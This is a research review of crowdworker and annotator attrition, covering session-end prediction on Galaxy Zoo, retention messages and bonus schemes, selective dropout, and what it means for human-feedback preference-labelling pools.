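The main experiments predicted whether an aggregate session would end within the next 20 tasks, or about three minutes. If someone classifies 100 galaxies and then leaves for an hour, roughly the last 20 data points are labeled positive and the first 80 negative. Positives made up 14 percent of data points. This base rate follows almost directly from session length, since 20 out of 135 tasks is 15 percent and some sessions have fewer than 20 tasks.

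Each data point had nearly 150 features, in three groups:

- Task features measured how much other volunteers had disagreed about the recent pictures, as a sign of difficulty.
- Session features included the number of tasks so far, the time spent on each and the variety of answers. Someone who presses the same button again and again may have stopped paying attention.
- Worker features described the person's history, such as usual session length, usual working hours and the gaps between sessions.

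The researchers calculated the history features over both a volunteer's whole record and the last ten sessions, to detect changes in habits. They avoided features specific to galaxies, so an analyst could compute similar ones for other repetitive work.

The best model was a set of boosted decision trees. A decision tree sorts cases with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person has already done more tasks than usual. Boosting adds small trees one at a time, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. Mao and colleagues trained the model on 500,000 data points, used 250,000 more to choose between methods and settings, and tested the chosen model on another 250,000. Every training point predated the test points. A random split would have let the model train on a volunteer's later sessions and then be tested on earlier ones. This kind of leak may have affected the Flightfox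 classifiers.

### How accurate the predictions were

Predictions of whether a session would end within a given number of tasks had an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.77. The AUC rose as the horizon increased from 5 tasks to 100, and it was generally higher for 30-minute stops than for 5-minute stops.

Mao and colleagues ranked cases by predicted risk and counted how many of the riskiest were within 20 tasks of a stop. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures and the 14 percent base rate.

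| Share of cases flagged (%) | Flagged cases that were about to stop (%) | Share of all imminent stops flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 85 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 79 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 72 | 5 |
| 5 | 54 | 19 |
| 10 | 44 | 31 |

A manager who acted only on the alarms behind the 85 percent figure would miss more than 99 percent of the moments just before a stop. Flagging a tenth of all cases would catch nearly a third of those moments, but most of the flags would be wrong.

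The most informative feature was the average number of tasks in a volunteer's last ten aggregate sessions, followed by the number of tasks over the volunteer's entire history. This suggests that much of the model's accuracy came from distinguishing people with short sessions from people with long ones, which is easier than detecting when someone loses interest.

An extreme example shows how much that alone can raise the AUC. Suppose half of all sessions have 30 tasks and the other half have 1,000. Each session contributes 20 positive data points, but a short one contributes only 10 negative points and a long one 980. A rule could ignore everything that happens during a session and give every point in a short session the same high risk and every point in a long session the same low risk. A random positive point has a 50 percent chance of coming from a short session, while a random negative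 point almost certainly comes from a long one. The rule therefore ranks about half of all positive-negative pairs correctly and ties on nearly all the rest. Since a tie counts as half, its AUC is 0.745.

Real sessions are less regular than this, and the Galaxy Zoo model used more than habits. Each group of features had some predictive value alone, including those that described only the current session. But adding the worker features to the session features greatly improved the predictions, and once the model had them, the difficulty of recent pictures added little. The Galaxy Zoo team had suspected that volunteers stay longer when the first few pictures are attractive. If so, the effect was either small or mostly captured by other features.

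### The cold start and the missing early leavers

A new project has no histories to learn from, a difficulty called the cold-start problem. To measure it, Mao and colleagues trained models on the first day, two days, three days, week, two weeks and month of their data, and tested each on the following week. Accuracy improved quickly over the first few days, but the AUC took almost a month to reach 0.75. Every model except the one-day model had the same number of training points, so the improvement came from more varied data and longer histories rather than more examples.

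Predictions were also worse for the quarter of volunteers with the fewest past sessions, and a separate model trained only on such volunteers did no better than the general one.

The researchers also tested whether a model goes out of date. They took models trained on data from the first day, week, two weeks and month, and applied them to five successive two-week periods after the first month. Accuracy didn't decline, which is good news for anyone who has to maintain such a model. But even in the last period, the models used each volunteer's latest behaviour to predict only the next few minutes. The result shows that the link between habits and session ends was stable over ten weeks of one project, but it doesn't show that a prediction about a particular volunteer would stay accurate for that long.

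All of these results exclude volunteers with fewer than ten uninterrupted sessions in the three months of data. More than 24 million data points remained because frequent volunteers cast most of the votes, but the cutoff may have excluded most volunteers. In a later version of the site, 67 percent of users had only one session in a year.

The exclusion also uses information that nobody would have when making the prediction. A volunteer's third session is in the data only if at least seven more followed, so the probability of exit is zero by construction in each of the first nine sessions.

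Even workers with no history may show signs that they will stop early. In a pay experiment described below, people who completed a quarter or less of a batch of tasks were slower on average from the beginning. A slow first task could have many causes, but the buyer can observe it on the first day.

### Choosing tasks by their effect on stopping

A prediction of when someone will stop can also influence which work they get. *Trustworthy Human Computation* (2022), a survey of research on using people as part of computer systems, describes how Ipeirotis and Gabrilovich recruited unpaid workers through an advertising platform and got them to continue by showing them the correct answers and other participants' performance. In *Getting More for Less* (2015), Kobren, Tan and colleagues, including Ipeirotis and Gabrilovich, then used a survival model to choose tasks and goals for such workers.

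Their model estimates the probability that a user will start another task after finishing one. It resembles the discrete-time survival model, with tasks in place of weeks. A logistic regression can estimate each probability from data on the user, the session so far and the task on offer. If the probability is 0.9 after each of five tasks, the chance that the user goes on to a sixth is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent.

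Kobren and colleagues used these probabilities to weigh the value of a task against the risk that it drives the user away. Suppose a hard task is worth 3 points to the system and an easy one 1 point, and that users continue 80 percent of the time after a hard task and 95 percent of the time after an easy one. A user who gets only hard tasks completes 1/(1 − 0.8), or 5, on average, for 15 points. A user who gets only easy tasks completes 20 on average, for 20 points, so easy tasks are the better choice. But if the model predicts that a user will almost certainly leave after the next task whatever it is, the system should offer a hard one, because there is little future participation to lose.

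The same reasoning applied to goals such as badges. Fixed goals could backfire because many users stopped as soon as they reached one. Goals adjusted to each user's predicted survival worked better. A model of stopping can therefore be useful even if nobody stays longer, provided it is used to get more valuable work out of the time people give. In preference labelling, however, assigning different comparisons to people who are about to leave would make it harder to tell a change in the pool of annotators from a change in the work they were given.

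### Messages timed by predicted stops

Mao and colleagues tested their model on old records. Segal, Gal and colleagues (2016), in *Intervention Strategies for Increasing Engagement in Crowdsourcing*, ran a version of it on the live site. They kept the 16 most informative features and trained the model to predict whether a user would end a session within 5 minutes, again counting a 30-minute break as the end of a session. Their training records included newcomers, and the average user had only 2.6 sessions. As in the earlier study, the model did better for people with longer histories.

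Between August and September 2015, the researchers randomly divided users into seven groups. One group received no messages. The other six received one of three messages, either when the model predicted a greater than 0.5 chance that a user would soon stop or at a random time. The first message began, "Please don't stop just yet. You've been extremely helpful so far." The second pointed users to the project's discussion site, and the third reassured them that they needn't worry about being right. Messages slid onto the screen for up to 15 seconds, at most once a session.

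Segal and colleagues report 3,377 users, three quarters of them new to the site. But the group sizes they give, six groups of 567 and one of 565, add up to 3,967, so one of these figures must be wrong.

Users who saw the "helpful" message at the predicted time completed 19.6 percent more tasks than those who saw it at a random time, a difference significant at the 5 percent level. None of the groups with random timing differed significantly from the group without messages, and neither of the other two messages had a clear effect even when shown at the predicted time. The researchers suspect that the link to the discussion site gave people a reason to leave the task.

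However, none of the groups stayed longer than the group without messages, which stayed 871 seconds on average. The users who completed more tasks did so by working faster. After the message they spent 26 seconds on each task, compared with 33.5 seconds in the group without messages. This 29 percent increase in speed more than accounts for the extra work. The model picked good moments to encourage people, but the encouragement did not delay the predicted stop.

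Working faster could also lower the quality of the answers. Segal and colleagues compared each group's answers with all earlier classifications of the same galaxies and found no significant difference between groups. This result is reassuring for galaxies, where a typical answer is usually a good one, but the same comparison would be a poor check for preference labels if the aim is to preserve disagreement between annotators.

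At the request of the site's administrators, the researchers excluded 33 extremely productive users, whom they identified by their rate of contribution. If that rate included work during the experiment, the exclusion could have removed people whom a message had made unusually productive. Testing three messages at the 5 percent level also gives about a 14 percent chance of at least one false positive.

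A second experiment makes it less likely that the first result was a false positive. From December 2015 to January 2016, 1,290 users received either no message or the "helpful" one, at a risk threshold of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. All three groups that got messages completed more tasks than the group that didn't, and the 0.5 group completed significantly more than the others. A threshold of 0.7 produces fewer false alarms, so it would be the best choice if only accuracy mattered. It may have done worse because it missed too many people, or because users nearly certain to leave are hard to persuade. A manager who sends retention offers to the annotators with the highest predicted risk could run into the same problem.

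### Paying people to continue

Unlike Galaxy Zoo, a labelling vendor can offer money. In *Scaling-Up the Crowd* (2014), Difallah, Catasta and colleagues used Mechanical Turk to test how the timing of bonuses affects the number of tasks a worker completes. Each worker was given 50 product-matching tasks, 50 pictures of butterflies to classify, or 20 searches for a company's phone number, and could stop at any point. The researchers recruited 50 workers for each combination of task and payment scheme.

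For the first two kinds of work, a worker who completed everything earned 50 cents in basic pay and up to about 50 cents in bonuses. A fixed scheme paid a 1-cent bonus for every task. A "training" scheme started at 1.96 cents and fell by 0.04 cents with each task, reaching zero at the end, to compensate people for the slow early tasks. An increasing scheme did the reverse. A milestone scheme paid accumulated bonuses only when the worker reached certain points, for instance 10 cents after every ten tasks. Another scheme drew bonuses at random.

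More workers finished the batch under the milestone scheme than under any other, for all three kinds of work. The training scheme retained more workers than the fixed and increasing schemes on the butterfly tasks, which took time to learn. The increasing scheme did badly on both butterflies and product matching, probably because workers felt underpaid and left before reaching the better-paid tasks. The fixed scheme, the usual arrangement in which every task pays the same, also retained workers poorly for all three kinds of work.

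The evidence for this ranking has some weaknesses. The researchers report no significance tests, and with 50 workers in each group, a gap of up to about 20 percentage points in the share who finish could be due to chance. They also filled each group with the first 50 people who accepted the work instead of assigning workers to schemes at random. Milestones succeeded consistently across three quite different tasks, so chance is less likely to explain that result than the others.

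In a follow-up, workers corrected English essays. Each run needed three corrections of each of ten essays, and the researchers repeated it five times under three payment schemes. The first, the milestone scheme, paid 20 cents an essay, plus bonuses of 20, 40 and 80 cents after the third, sixth and tenth. The second paid 20 cents an essay with no bonus, and the third paid 34 cents an essay. A worker who corrected all ten essays would earn $3.40 under the first and third schemes, but one who left after two would earn 40 cents under the first and 68 cents under the third.

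Runs with milestones had fewer workers, who each did more, and finished 33 percent sooner on average than runs that paid 20 cents. Part of this gain may come from higher pay, since the two schemes ran at the same time and workers could choose the better offer. The 34-cent runs finished soonest because they attracted more workers, but they used the full $4.20 of extra money. The milestone runs used $2.44 of it on average, because workers who stopped early forfeited their next bonus.

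"Retention" in these experiments means finishing a batch, which took 12 to 26 minutes in the first experiment and about 45 minutes for a worker who corrected every essay. A milestone gives people no particular reason to continue once they reach it, and Kobren and colleagues saw many users stop once they reached a fixed goal. A large bonus at the end of a month might therefore delay some exits by a few days and then produce a cluster of them.

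Henley, DiGennaro Reed and colleagues (2016), in *A crowdsourced nickel-and-dime approach to analog OBM research*, studied the size of the payment instead of its timing. (OBM stands for organizational behavior management.) They hired 88 Mechanical Turk workers and paid them either 5 or 10 cents each time they completed a required amount of work. The requirement kept rising, so the pay per unit of effort kept falling until the worker reached their breakpoint, the point at which they stopped working.

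The researchers then drew Kaplan-Meier curves with the amount of required work on the horizontal axis instead of time. Economists would read such a curve as a demand curve, with required effort in place of price. Attrition is inelastic where a 10 percent rise in the requirement causes less than 10 percent of the remaining workers to leave, and elastic where it causes more to leave. An employer can use the boundary between the two to find the requirement that yields the most work per person hired. Suppose 60 percent of workers would complete a requirement of 100 units, 40 percent one of 200, and 15 percent one of 400. The expected output per person hired is 60, 80 and 60 units, so 200 is the best of the three requirements.

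Breakpoints differed significantly between the two groups, and *A crowdsourced nickel-and-dime approach to analog OBM research* reports "greater inelastic attrition" among the workers who earned 5 cents. This phrase describes how sensitive attrition was to extra work, and does not mean that lower pay kept more people. For example, a poorly paid group could lose many members at the start and few later because only the most persistent remain. The study is useful to a labelling pool mainly for its method, which would let a vendor compare pay rates by the whole course of attrition instead of a single dropout percentage. Its numbers apply to an artificial task designed to make everyone quit eventually.

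Researchers can no longer repeat these pay experiments in their original setting, Mechanical Turk. Amazon permanently closed the platform on September 30, 2026, according to CloudResearch's *Connect* (2026), a page for a competing service.

### From minutes to months

Studies that ask the same people to return are more relevant to annotator attrition. Auer, Behrend and colleagues (2021), in *Pay for performance, satisfaction and retention in longitudinal crowdsourced research*, hired 359 Mechanical Turk workers for repeated participation and varied both their initial pay and later raises. Pay significantly predicted attrition but had no substantial influence on performance, so label buyers may be able to use pay to affect who stays without affecting how well they work. Ritchey, Jimenez-Gomez and Podlesnik (2023), in *Effects of pay rate and instructions on attrition in crowdsourcing research*,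 point to options besides pay, noting that earlier Mechanical Turk studies had reduced attrition by explaining the requirements in advance and describing how dropouts harm the research.

Messages may also bring back people who have already stopped. Segal and colleagues cite their own earlier experiment, in which emailing volunteers several days after their last contribution raised the share who returned. Sending those emails required only a record of when each volunteer last contributed, not a forecast of who would stop in the next five minutes.

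Forecasting exit is probably harder than forecasting the end of a session, partly because exit is rarer. Suppose a model's risk scores for leavers and stayers follow two bell curves of equal width, with averages 0.95 standard deviations apart, which gives an AUC of 0.75. If 14 percent of cases are positive, as on Galaxy Zoo, about 41 percent of the riskiest tenth will be positive, close to the 44 percent that Mao and colleagues observed. If instead 5 percent of workers leave in a month, roughly the rate implied by the Mechanical Turk half-life, only about 17 percent of the riskiest tenth would leave at the same AUC. That error rate may be acceptable for sending a friendly message, but not for paying an expensive bonus or quietly giving someone's work to a replacement.

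It is also unclear whether a model of exit could reach the same AUC, because habits that help predict sessions can mislead about exit. *Trustworthy Human Computation* describes FROG, a system that predicts when a worker will be available from the times they worked before. It uses kernel density estimation, which places a small bump at each past working time and adds the bumps into a smooth curve. If someone has worked most evenings at eight, the curve peaks at eight. If they quit, the peak remains until enough evenings without work have changed the record, so the forecast is most wrong soon after they leave, when a manager would most like a warning.

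Some causes of exit lie outside a worker's behaviour, such as the supply of work. Lo et al., in *Commitment on Crowdsourcing Platforms*, analysed volunteers who handled donations, either one at a time or through a standing commitment. For those without a commitment, each additional available donation multiplied the odds of dropping out by about 0.97. In the model's reference location, ten more would lower the predicted dropout probability from 27 to 20 percent. The number of available donations made no detectable difference to volunteers with a commitment. Their predicted dropout probability was only about 4 percent, though people who commit are presumably keener to begin with. The Galaxy Zoo features don't include the supply of work, which matters little on a site with hundreds of thousands of pictures to classify, but paid workers who run out of tasks have a good reason to go elsewhere.

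Existing records could support a direct test of long-range prediction. An analyst would create one row per worker per week, starting with the worker's first task, and use only information from before that week. The label would be whether the worker did anything in the following three months, and the analyst would treat people who had no work available separately. As in the Galaxy Zoo study, the analyst would train the model on earlier weeks and test it on later ones. The three-month window for every training row would also have to end before the test period began, or the training labels would contain information from that period. The test rows need their own three months, so even the smallest test would require more than six months of records, over twice as much as Mao and colleagues used.

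## Whether workers who leave judge differently from those who stay

Even a perfect forecast of who will leave would not show whether the labels will change, because that depends on how the leavers would have answered. Suppose a share q of annotators leaves, and let S and L be the shares of stayers and leavers who prefer answer a to answer b. The preference of the whole pool is (1 − q)S + qL, so the error from relying on the stayers alone is

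S − [(1 − q)S + qL] = q(S − L)

Suppose 40 percent of workers leave, and 70 percent of those who stay prefer response a, compared with 50 percent of those who leave. The stayers' judgments then overstate the full pool's support for a by 0.4 × 20, or 8 percentage points. If both groups prefer a at the same rate, the error is zero.

The formula also works for accuracy, with S and L as the shares who give the right answer. Losing people who are often wrong improves the data when a question has a right answer, but losing one side distorts the data when careful people can reasonably disagree. Most researchers who compared leavers with stayers measured accuracy, in work other than preference labelling.

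### Accuracy in abandoned tasks

Platforms normally discard unfinished work, but Han and colleagues ran their relevance-judgment tasks through their own server, which logged every step, so they could compare 7,067 submitted tasks with 11,563 abandoned ones. Each task contained a search topic and eight documents. Workers rated each document's relevance on a four-level scale and explained each rating in writing.

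Agreement with expert ratings, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance), averaged 0.74 for submitted tasks and 0.33 for abandoned ones. It was lower for abandoned tasks on all 18 topics. However, most abandoned tasks contained no judgments.

| When the worker abandoned the task | Tasks | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before judging any document | 7,703 | 67 |
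| After one document | 1,105 | 10 |
| After two to seven documents | 600 | 5 |
| After all eight, having failed the quality checks | 1,106 | 10 |
| During or after a repeat attempt | 1,049 | 9 |

The 0.33 figure can describe only the 3,860 tasks with at least one judgment. In 56 percent of those, the worker had judged all eight documents and failed the checks at least once. To pass, workers had to answer a question about the topic, spend at least 20 seconds on six or more documents, and rate a clearly relevant document above a clearly irrelevant one. So inaccurate work was often part of why a task ended up in the abandoned group, and the gap between 0.74 and 0.33 probably overstates how much worse people judge when they leave by choice.

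The researchers also lost some good work because of the checks. About a third of the workers in abandoned tasks had an alpha above 0.66, compared with 72 percent in submitted tasks. Nearly a tenth reached that level while spending less than half a minute per document, and Han and colleagues note that the 20-second rule may have blocked some fast, accurate workers.

Of 4,449 workers, 812 belonged to both groups, having submitted a task on at least one topic and abandoned every attempt at another. They were about as accurate on the topics they finished as people who finished everything they started, but on the others they were about as inaccurate as people who never finished anything. Han and colleagues infer that no workers are absolutely good or bad, only poor at certain topics. Part of this pattern follows from sorting tasks by their outcome, since a normally careful person who has a careless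 hour may fail the checks and give up. Still, a single risk score for each worker would miss people who abandon some topics but not others. A preference annotator might likewise keep comparing answers about cooking but skip those about medicine, which would change who judges medical answers even though nobody had left the pool.

Relevance judgments are used to rank search systems, so the researchers also checked whether the accuracy gap changed the rankings. They measured agreement with the experts' ranking by Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of systems in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Tau was 0.75 for the ranking based on submitted tasks and 0.68 for the one based on abandoned tasks. Ignoring ties, 87.5 and 84 percent of pairs were in the experts' order.

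The large gap in individual accuracy therefore became a small gap in the rankings, probably because the researchers took a majority vote on each document and then averaged over many documents. This cancels random mistakes but not mistakes that most workers share. The two crowd rankings did differ on the best systems, which matter most to someone choosing a system. However, measuring the effect of losing the unfinished work would require comparing a ranking based on all the judgments with one based only on the submitted tasks.

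In another experiment, Han and colleagues varied the pay, length and quality checks of a similar task, and aimed to collect 100 completed tasks under each condition.

| Condition | Abandoned (%) |
|---|---|
| Six documents, 30 cents, no checks | 47 |
| Six documents, 10 cents, no checks | 52 |
| Three documents, 15 cents, no checks | 52 |
| Six documents, 30 cents, with checks | 92 |

If each condition reached its 100 completed tasks, there were 90 abandonments without checks and about 1,080 with them. Cutting the pay by two thirds added only about 17. Han and colleagues caution that workers who failed the checks three times could not try again, so the buyer in effect rejected them. Whether these departures count as abandonment or rejection, the checks affected whose judgments the researchers received far more than pay did.

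### How a quality rule selects who stays

A quality rule can change a pool even if every worker's accuracy stays the same. In *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016) analysed about nine million picture annotations by Mechanical Turk workers, who wrote descriptions, wrote questions with answers, or voted on whether other workers' answers were right. Among workers who completed at least 100 tasks, average accuracy between the start and end of their time on the project went from 97.9 to 96.6 percent for descriptions, from 88.4 to 87.5 percent for questions, and from 88.1 to 89.0 percent for votes.

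These figures describe only workers who stayed. The 100-task minimum excluded about 75 percent of those who wrote descriptions and about 95 percent of those who did either of the other jobs. Workers whose accuracy was falling quickly may have quit before reaching 100 tasks. For the votes, accuracy meant agreement with the majority, so a worker who disagreed for good reasons would have counted as inaccurate.

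Hata and colleagues then tested whether workers adjust their effort to the buyer's standard. Each task contained 58 yes-or-no questions about whether a phrase correctly described part of a picture, including three with known answers. A worker's rating was the share of the last 30 known-answer questions they got right. The researchers randomly required a rating of either 96 or 70 percent, and either showed workers their rating and the threshold or hid both. They rejected tasks from workers below the threshold, unless the worker got all three known-answer questions in that task right.

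Average accuracy was between 93 and 95 percent in all four groups, and the threshold had no significant effect on it. Many people left rather than improve their work to meet the higher standard. In the group with a visible 96 percent threshold, 200 of 267 workers stopped once their rating had dropped below it. In the group with a visible 70 percent threshold, almost everyone whose rating fell too low kept working.

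Under such a rule, one mistake in 30 gives a worker a rating of 96.7 percent and two give 93.3 percent, so a second mistake puts the worker below the higher threshold. The table gives the chance that a worker is below each threshold at a given moment, if mistakes are independent.

| Worker's true accuracy | Below 96% | Below 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 12% | under 1% |
| 95% | 45% | under 1% |
| 90% | 82% | under 1% |

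If workers quit when they see a rating below the threshold, the less accurate ones leave first and the buyer never has to dismiss anyone. The 96 percent threshold is also rather crude, because median accuracy in a pilot study was 95.5 percent and a typical worker would often have fallen below the threshold through bad luck alone.

The figure of 200 in 267 probably exaggerates the effect of the rule. Fewer than 10 percent of workers were still active by the fiftieth task, so many of the 200 would have stopped soon anyway. A comparison between groups is better evidence. Retention was significantly lower when the 96 percent threshold was visible than when it was hidden. Yet the two groups, each with 267 active workers, completed almost the same number of tasks, 2,702 and 2,630. The visible threshold seems to have concentrated the work among fewer people rather than reduced it.

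Accuracy was so stable that a worker's average over their first five tasks predicted their accuracy near the end of their stay with a mean error of 3.4 percentage points, compared with 6.9 points for assuming every worker was average. Hata and colleagues tested this only on people who completed at least 200 tasks. If it also holds for those who leave sooner, a buyer could use the few labels they completed to estimate what they would have contributed had they stayed.

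The mix of workers changed even though accuracy stayed stable. The long-term workers were older and more often women than the project's workforce as a whole, and 73 percent of those who answered a survey were women.

When a buyer replaces everyone who leaves, the effect on the judgments depends on how the replacements differ from the leavers. Roitero, Soprano and colleagues (2021), in *Can the Crowd Judge Truthfulness?*, asked Mechanical Turk workers to judge statements about COVID-19 in four rounds over several months. Workers who returned for another round were nearly always at least as accurate as those who took part only once. The returning workers had also practised the task, so the comparison can't separate the effect of experience from the effect of who chose to return. Agreement with professional fact-checkers was lower in the last two rounds than in the first two, and the average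 time per statement fell from 222 seconds in the first round to 140 in the last. New recruits may therefore be worse than the people they replace, even if the buyer recruits them the same way.

### When the leavers hold a different opinion

*The pitfall of experimenting on the web* (Zhou and Fishbach, 2016) showed that dropout can produce a false finding even when accuracy is not at issue. It reported attrition of 30 to 50 percent in online versions of standard psychology experiments. *Thinking About Eyeliner Makes You Weigh Less* (Collins) describes how Zhou and Fishbach asked 198 people for their position on gun control, asked half to explain it in writing, and then asked everyone for their position again. In the writing group 36 percent dropped out, most of whom opposed gun control, while nobody dropped out of the other group.

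Suppose each group starts with 50 supporters and 50 opponents of gun control, and that 27 opponents and 9 supporters drop out of the writing group. Of the 64 people who remain, 41, or 64 percent, support gun control, compared with 50 percent in the other group. A researcher who ignored the dropouts would conclude that explaining one's position raises support by 14 points, although nobody has changed their mind. With q at 0.36, S at 64 percent and L at 25 percent, the formula gives the same error of 0.36 × 39, or 14 points.

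Hidden questions with known answers would not have revealed the problem, because the opponents of gun control weren't wrong about anything. A preference-labelling project that asks for written reasons could lose one side of a disagreement in the same way. It is unclear why the opponents were more reluctant to write, so the experiment can't be used to predict which side that would be.

In a separate experiment, Zhou and Fishbach halved attrition by telling people how important it was not to quit midway and having them copy out a promise to answer open-ended questions. In the example above, if only 14 opponents and 4 supporters left, support among the remaining 82 people would be 56 percent. The false effect would shrink to 6 points but not disappear, because lower attrition reduces q without necessarily changing the difference between S and L.

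Stayers can also differ from leavers in how strictly they judge. For *WarBias* (2026), annotators checked a benchmark of stereotypes about displaced people and veterans. The six annotators who reviewed 40 or more items rejected a smaller share than the others did. Each of the six also rejected fewer items after their twentieth than before it. Without a real trend, all six would move in the same direction about 3 percent of the time. Rejections therefore fell over a long session partly because stricter annotators had left and partly because those who remained became less strict.

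A project can check for selective loss by recording people's opinions before they can leave. In *The Many Dimensions of Truthfulness*, Soprano, Roitero and colleagues (2021) asked Mechanical Turk workers about their politics before having them assess politicians' statements. Of 681 workers, 200 finished, 355 abandoned the task and 126 failed the quality checks too many times. Among those who finished, 46 percent considered themselves Democrats and 28 percent Republicans. Comparing these shares with those among the 355 would show whether leaving was related to politics, and comparing them with those among the 126 would show whether failing the checks was. Such differences could matter even though the statements had been fact-checked, because earlier studies that Roitero and colleagues review found workers more lenient towards politicians from their own party.

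### What null results can rule out

Some studies have found no differences between workers who leave and those who stay. In *A Culturally-Aware Tool for Crowdworkers*, Toxtli, Curtis and Savage (2024) recruited 126 workers on Toloka for a two-week experiment, and 55 completed it. They found no significant association between dropping out and whether workers preferred to do one task at a time or several at once (p = 0.16), a preference that some theorists attribute to culture. They suggest that this and similar tests help dispel concerns about survivorship bias.

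The test is too small to show that leavers and stayers judge alike. It covered 77 people, so if all 55 stayers were among them, it included only 22 of the 71 leavers. People who prefer one task at a time made up 56 percent of the leavers and 42 percent of the stayers. With groups of 22 and 55, the 95 percent confidence interval for this 14-point difference runs from about −10 to +39 points, which includes both no difference and a very large one. An 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 14 points would have required roughly 200 leavers and 200 stayers. The trait also concerns how people organise their time, so even a precise null result would not show that the two groups judge alike.

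Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017), in *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied choices that are closer to preferences. They paid 113 people to play, on 20 consecutive weekdays, a game in which each player could cooperate with a partner or exploit them. Ninety-four met the attendance requirement, helped by a $20 bonus for completing at least 18 sessions. About 40 percent of those 94 kept cooperating for as long as their partner did, although it cost them money. The researchers found no significant differences between dropouts and the rest, but there were only 19 dropouts. If 40 percent of people have a trait, the estimated difference in its frequency between two groups of these sizes has a margin of error of about 24 percentage points.

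Even in a large sample, similar dropout rates across conditions don't show that the same kinds of people left each one. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) reports an experiment on spoken conversations with AI in which 186 of 870 participants failed to complete the study. Dropout rates did not differ significantly between the four conditions (p = 0.064), and the paper concludes that attrition was largely random with respect to the study's content. But if two groups each start with 50 men and 50 women, and 20 men leave the first while 20 women leave the second, both lose 20 percent of their members, and the first becomes 62.5 percent women while the second becomes 37.5 percent women.

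### Mistaking dissent for carelessness

Where no right answer exists, buyers often judge annotators by how often they agree with others. This can remove careful people and keep careless ones. Suppose 70 annotators prefer short answers and 30 prefer detailed ones, and this difference decides a fifth of all comparisons, while everyone agrees on the rest. A careful annotator who prefers detail will agree with the majority 80 percent of the time. An annotator who shares the majority's taste but tosses a coin on a random fifth of comparisons will agree 90 percent of the time. A rule that requires 85 percent agreement would remove all 30 annotators who prefer detail and keep the one who tosses coins.

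*Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) found a similar problem in methods for filtering out spam, meaning answers from people who don't try to do the task properly. Most spammers' answers were distributed similarly to those of good annotators, and the spammers whom the methods could reliably identify tended to follow a fixed pattern. Spammers were often less random than other annotators, although many filters are built on the assumption that they are more random. Under most of the methods tested, removing more people narrowed the range of opinion without catching spam more accurately, so the filters worked best when they removed very few people.

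Statistical models can try to separate the two kinds of disagreement. *NUTMEG* (2025) presents a model that estimates each annotator's competence while allowing for systematic differences between groups. In simulations, its estimates correlated with true competence at 0.81 on average, and it did about equally well for majority and minority groups. It performs worse when too few members of a minority judge the same item, a situation that selective attrition creates.

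Annotators may also leave because they expect a buyer to treat dissent as error. In *All Those Wasted Hours*, Han, Roitero and colleagues (2019) surveyed 100 workers on each of two platforms about why they abandon tasks. Nearly 32 percent of those on Figure Eight mentioned subjective tasks and doubts about how the buyer would evaluate their answers, compared with 1 percent on Mechanical Turk. On Figure Eight, 28 percent worried about threats to their accuracy record, compared with 5 percent on Mechanical Turk. These gaps suggest that the reluctance depends on how a platform evaluates people and not just on the work. Workers who suspect that their tastes are unusual have the most to fear from such evaluation, so they may be the most likely to leave, though the survey did not test this.

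A buyer can reduce the risk by judging how people work instead of which answer they choose. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a preference-labelling project that did so. Annotators had to justify 28 percent of their choices in writing, and the project removed those who repeatedly gave poor explanations, pasted in text or seemed to use AI. Someone with unusual tastes could pass by explaining them well. The rule still favours people who are willing and able to write, and the gun-control experiment shows that a request for written reasons can itself drive out people on one side.

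## Leaving in human-feedback pools

AI developers have published a little about the size of their annotator pools and almost nothing about how long people stay in them. Journalists and unions have supplied part of the missing information, but they have counted only departures that companies initiated. Nobody appears to have published a survival analysis of a preference-labelling pool, or even a count of voluntary exits from one. To judge whether the predictors from contests and volunteer projects would predict exits from such a pool, an analyst has to compare working conditions.

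### Who supplies the labels

The best-documented pools date from 2022 and 2023. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data vendor Scale AI. Candidates had to pass a test of how well they recognised harmful answers and allowed for the preferences of different groups. Contractors then ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt. Ranking nine answers produces 36 comparisons, so one person could add 36 preference labels in a single task.

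For its early feedback pool, Anthropic invited experienced US workers on Mechanical Turk to chat with a model and choose the better of two answers at each turn. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), roughly 20 of these workers supplied about 80 percent of the data. The project's datasets contain about 162,000 comparisons. If the 80 percent share held throughout, the 20 workers supplied an average of about 6,500 comparisons each. Losing one of them would then have cut the flow of new labels by about 4 percent, more than losing dozens of occasional workers.

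The researchers then read the prolific workers' conversations and drew up a list of "select" workers to keep employing, chosen for the sophistication and variety of their writing rather than their agreement with anyone else's labels. They also banned a small number who supplied very poor data. Counting bans alone would not show how this selection changed the pool. The selection also favoured people who had already stayed long enough to become prolific.

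Anthropic's researchers say they did not hold the pool fixed, and they think its quality probably improved as the project went on. They say a change in the pool may be one reason the gaps between models' scores were smaller than in an earlier experiment, but they think the main difference was a change in how the models generated answers. Without figures on how many workers joined and left, outsiders cannot tell how much turnover contributed.

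Volunteer projects can be much larger. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a public effort in which more than 13,500 volunteers completed over 625,000 tasks, including writing messages, rating them and ranking answers. They averaged about 46 tasks each, but a small number of power users contributed a significant share. The organisers expected people to leave, so they divided each conversation into single steps that different volunteers could complete. If someone wrote one reply and never returned, another person could continue the conversation. This protects unfinished work when volunteers leave, but it doesn't preserve the mix of people who judge the answers.

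The OpenAssistant data are of limited use for studying attrition among preference labellers. Each message has a collection time, but the published ranks combine several people's judgments, so they do not show when any one person stopped ranking. The organisers also surveyed volunteers about their motives and satisfaction, but they announced the survey on the project's chat server, where people who had quit were unlikely to see it. Only 270 people, about 2 percent of the volunteers, had answered when the paper appeared.

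*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) attaches a pseudonymous identifier to every rating. The researchers recruited 1,500 people through Prolific, a platform for research participants. Each person filled in a survey about themselves, then talked to language models and scored the answers. The work took 70 minutes on average and paid £9 an hour, and the researchers collected all the data within a month. Because each person did only one short job, there was no continuing pool to leave.

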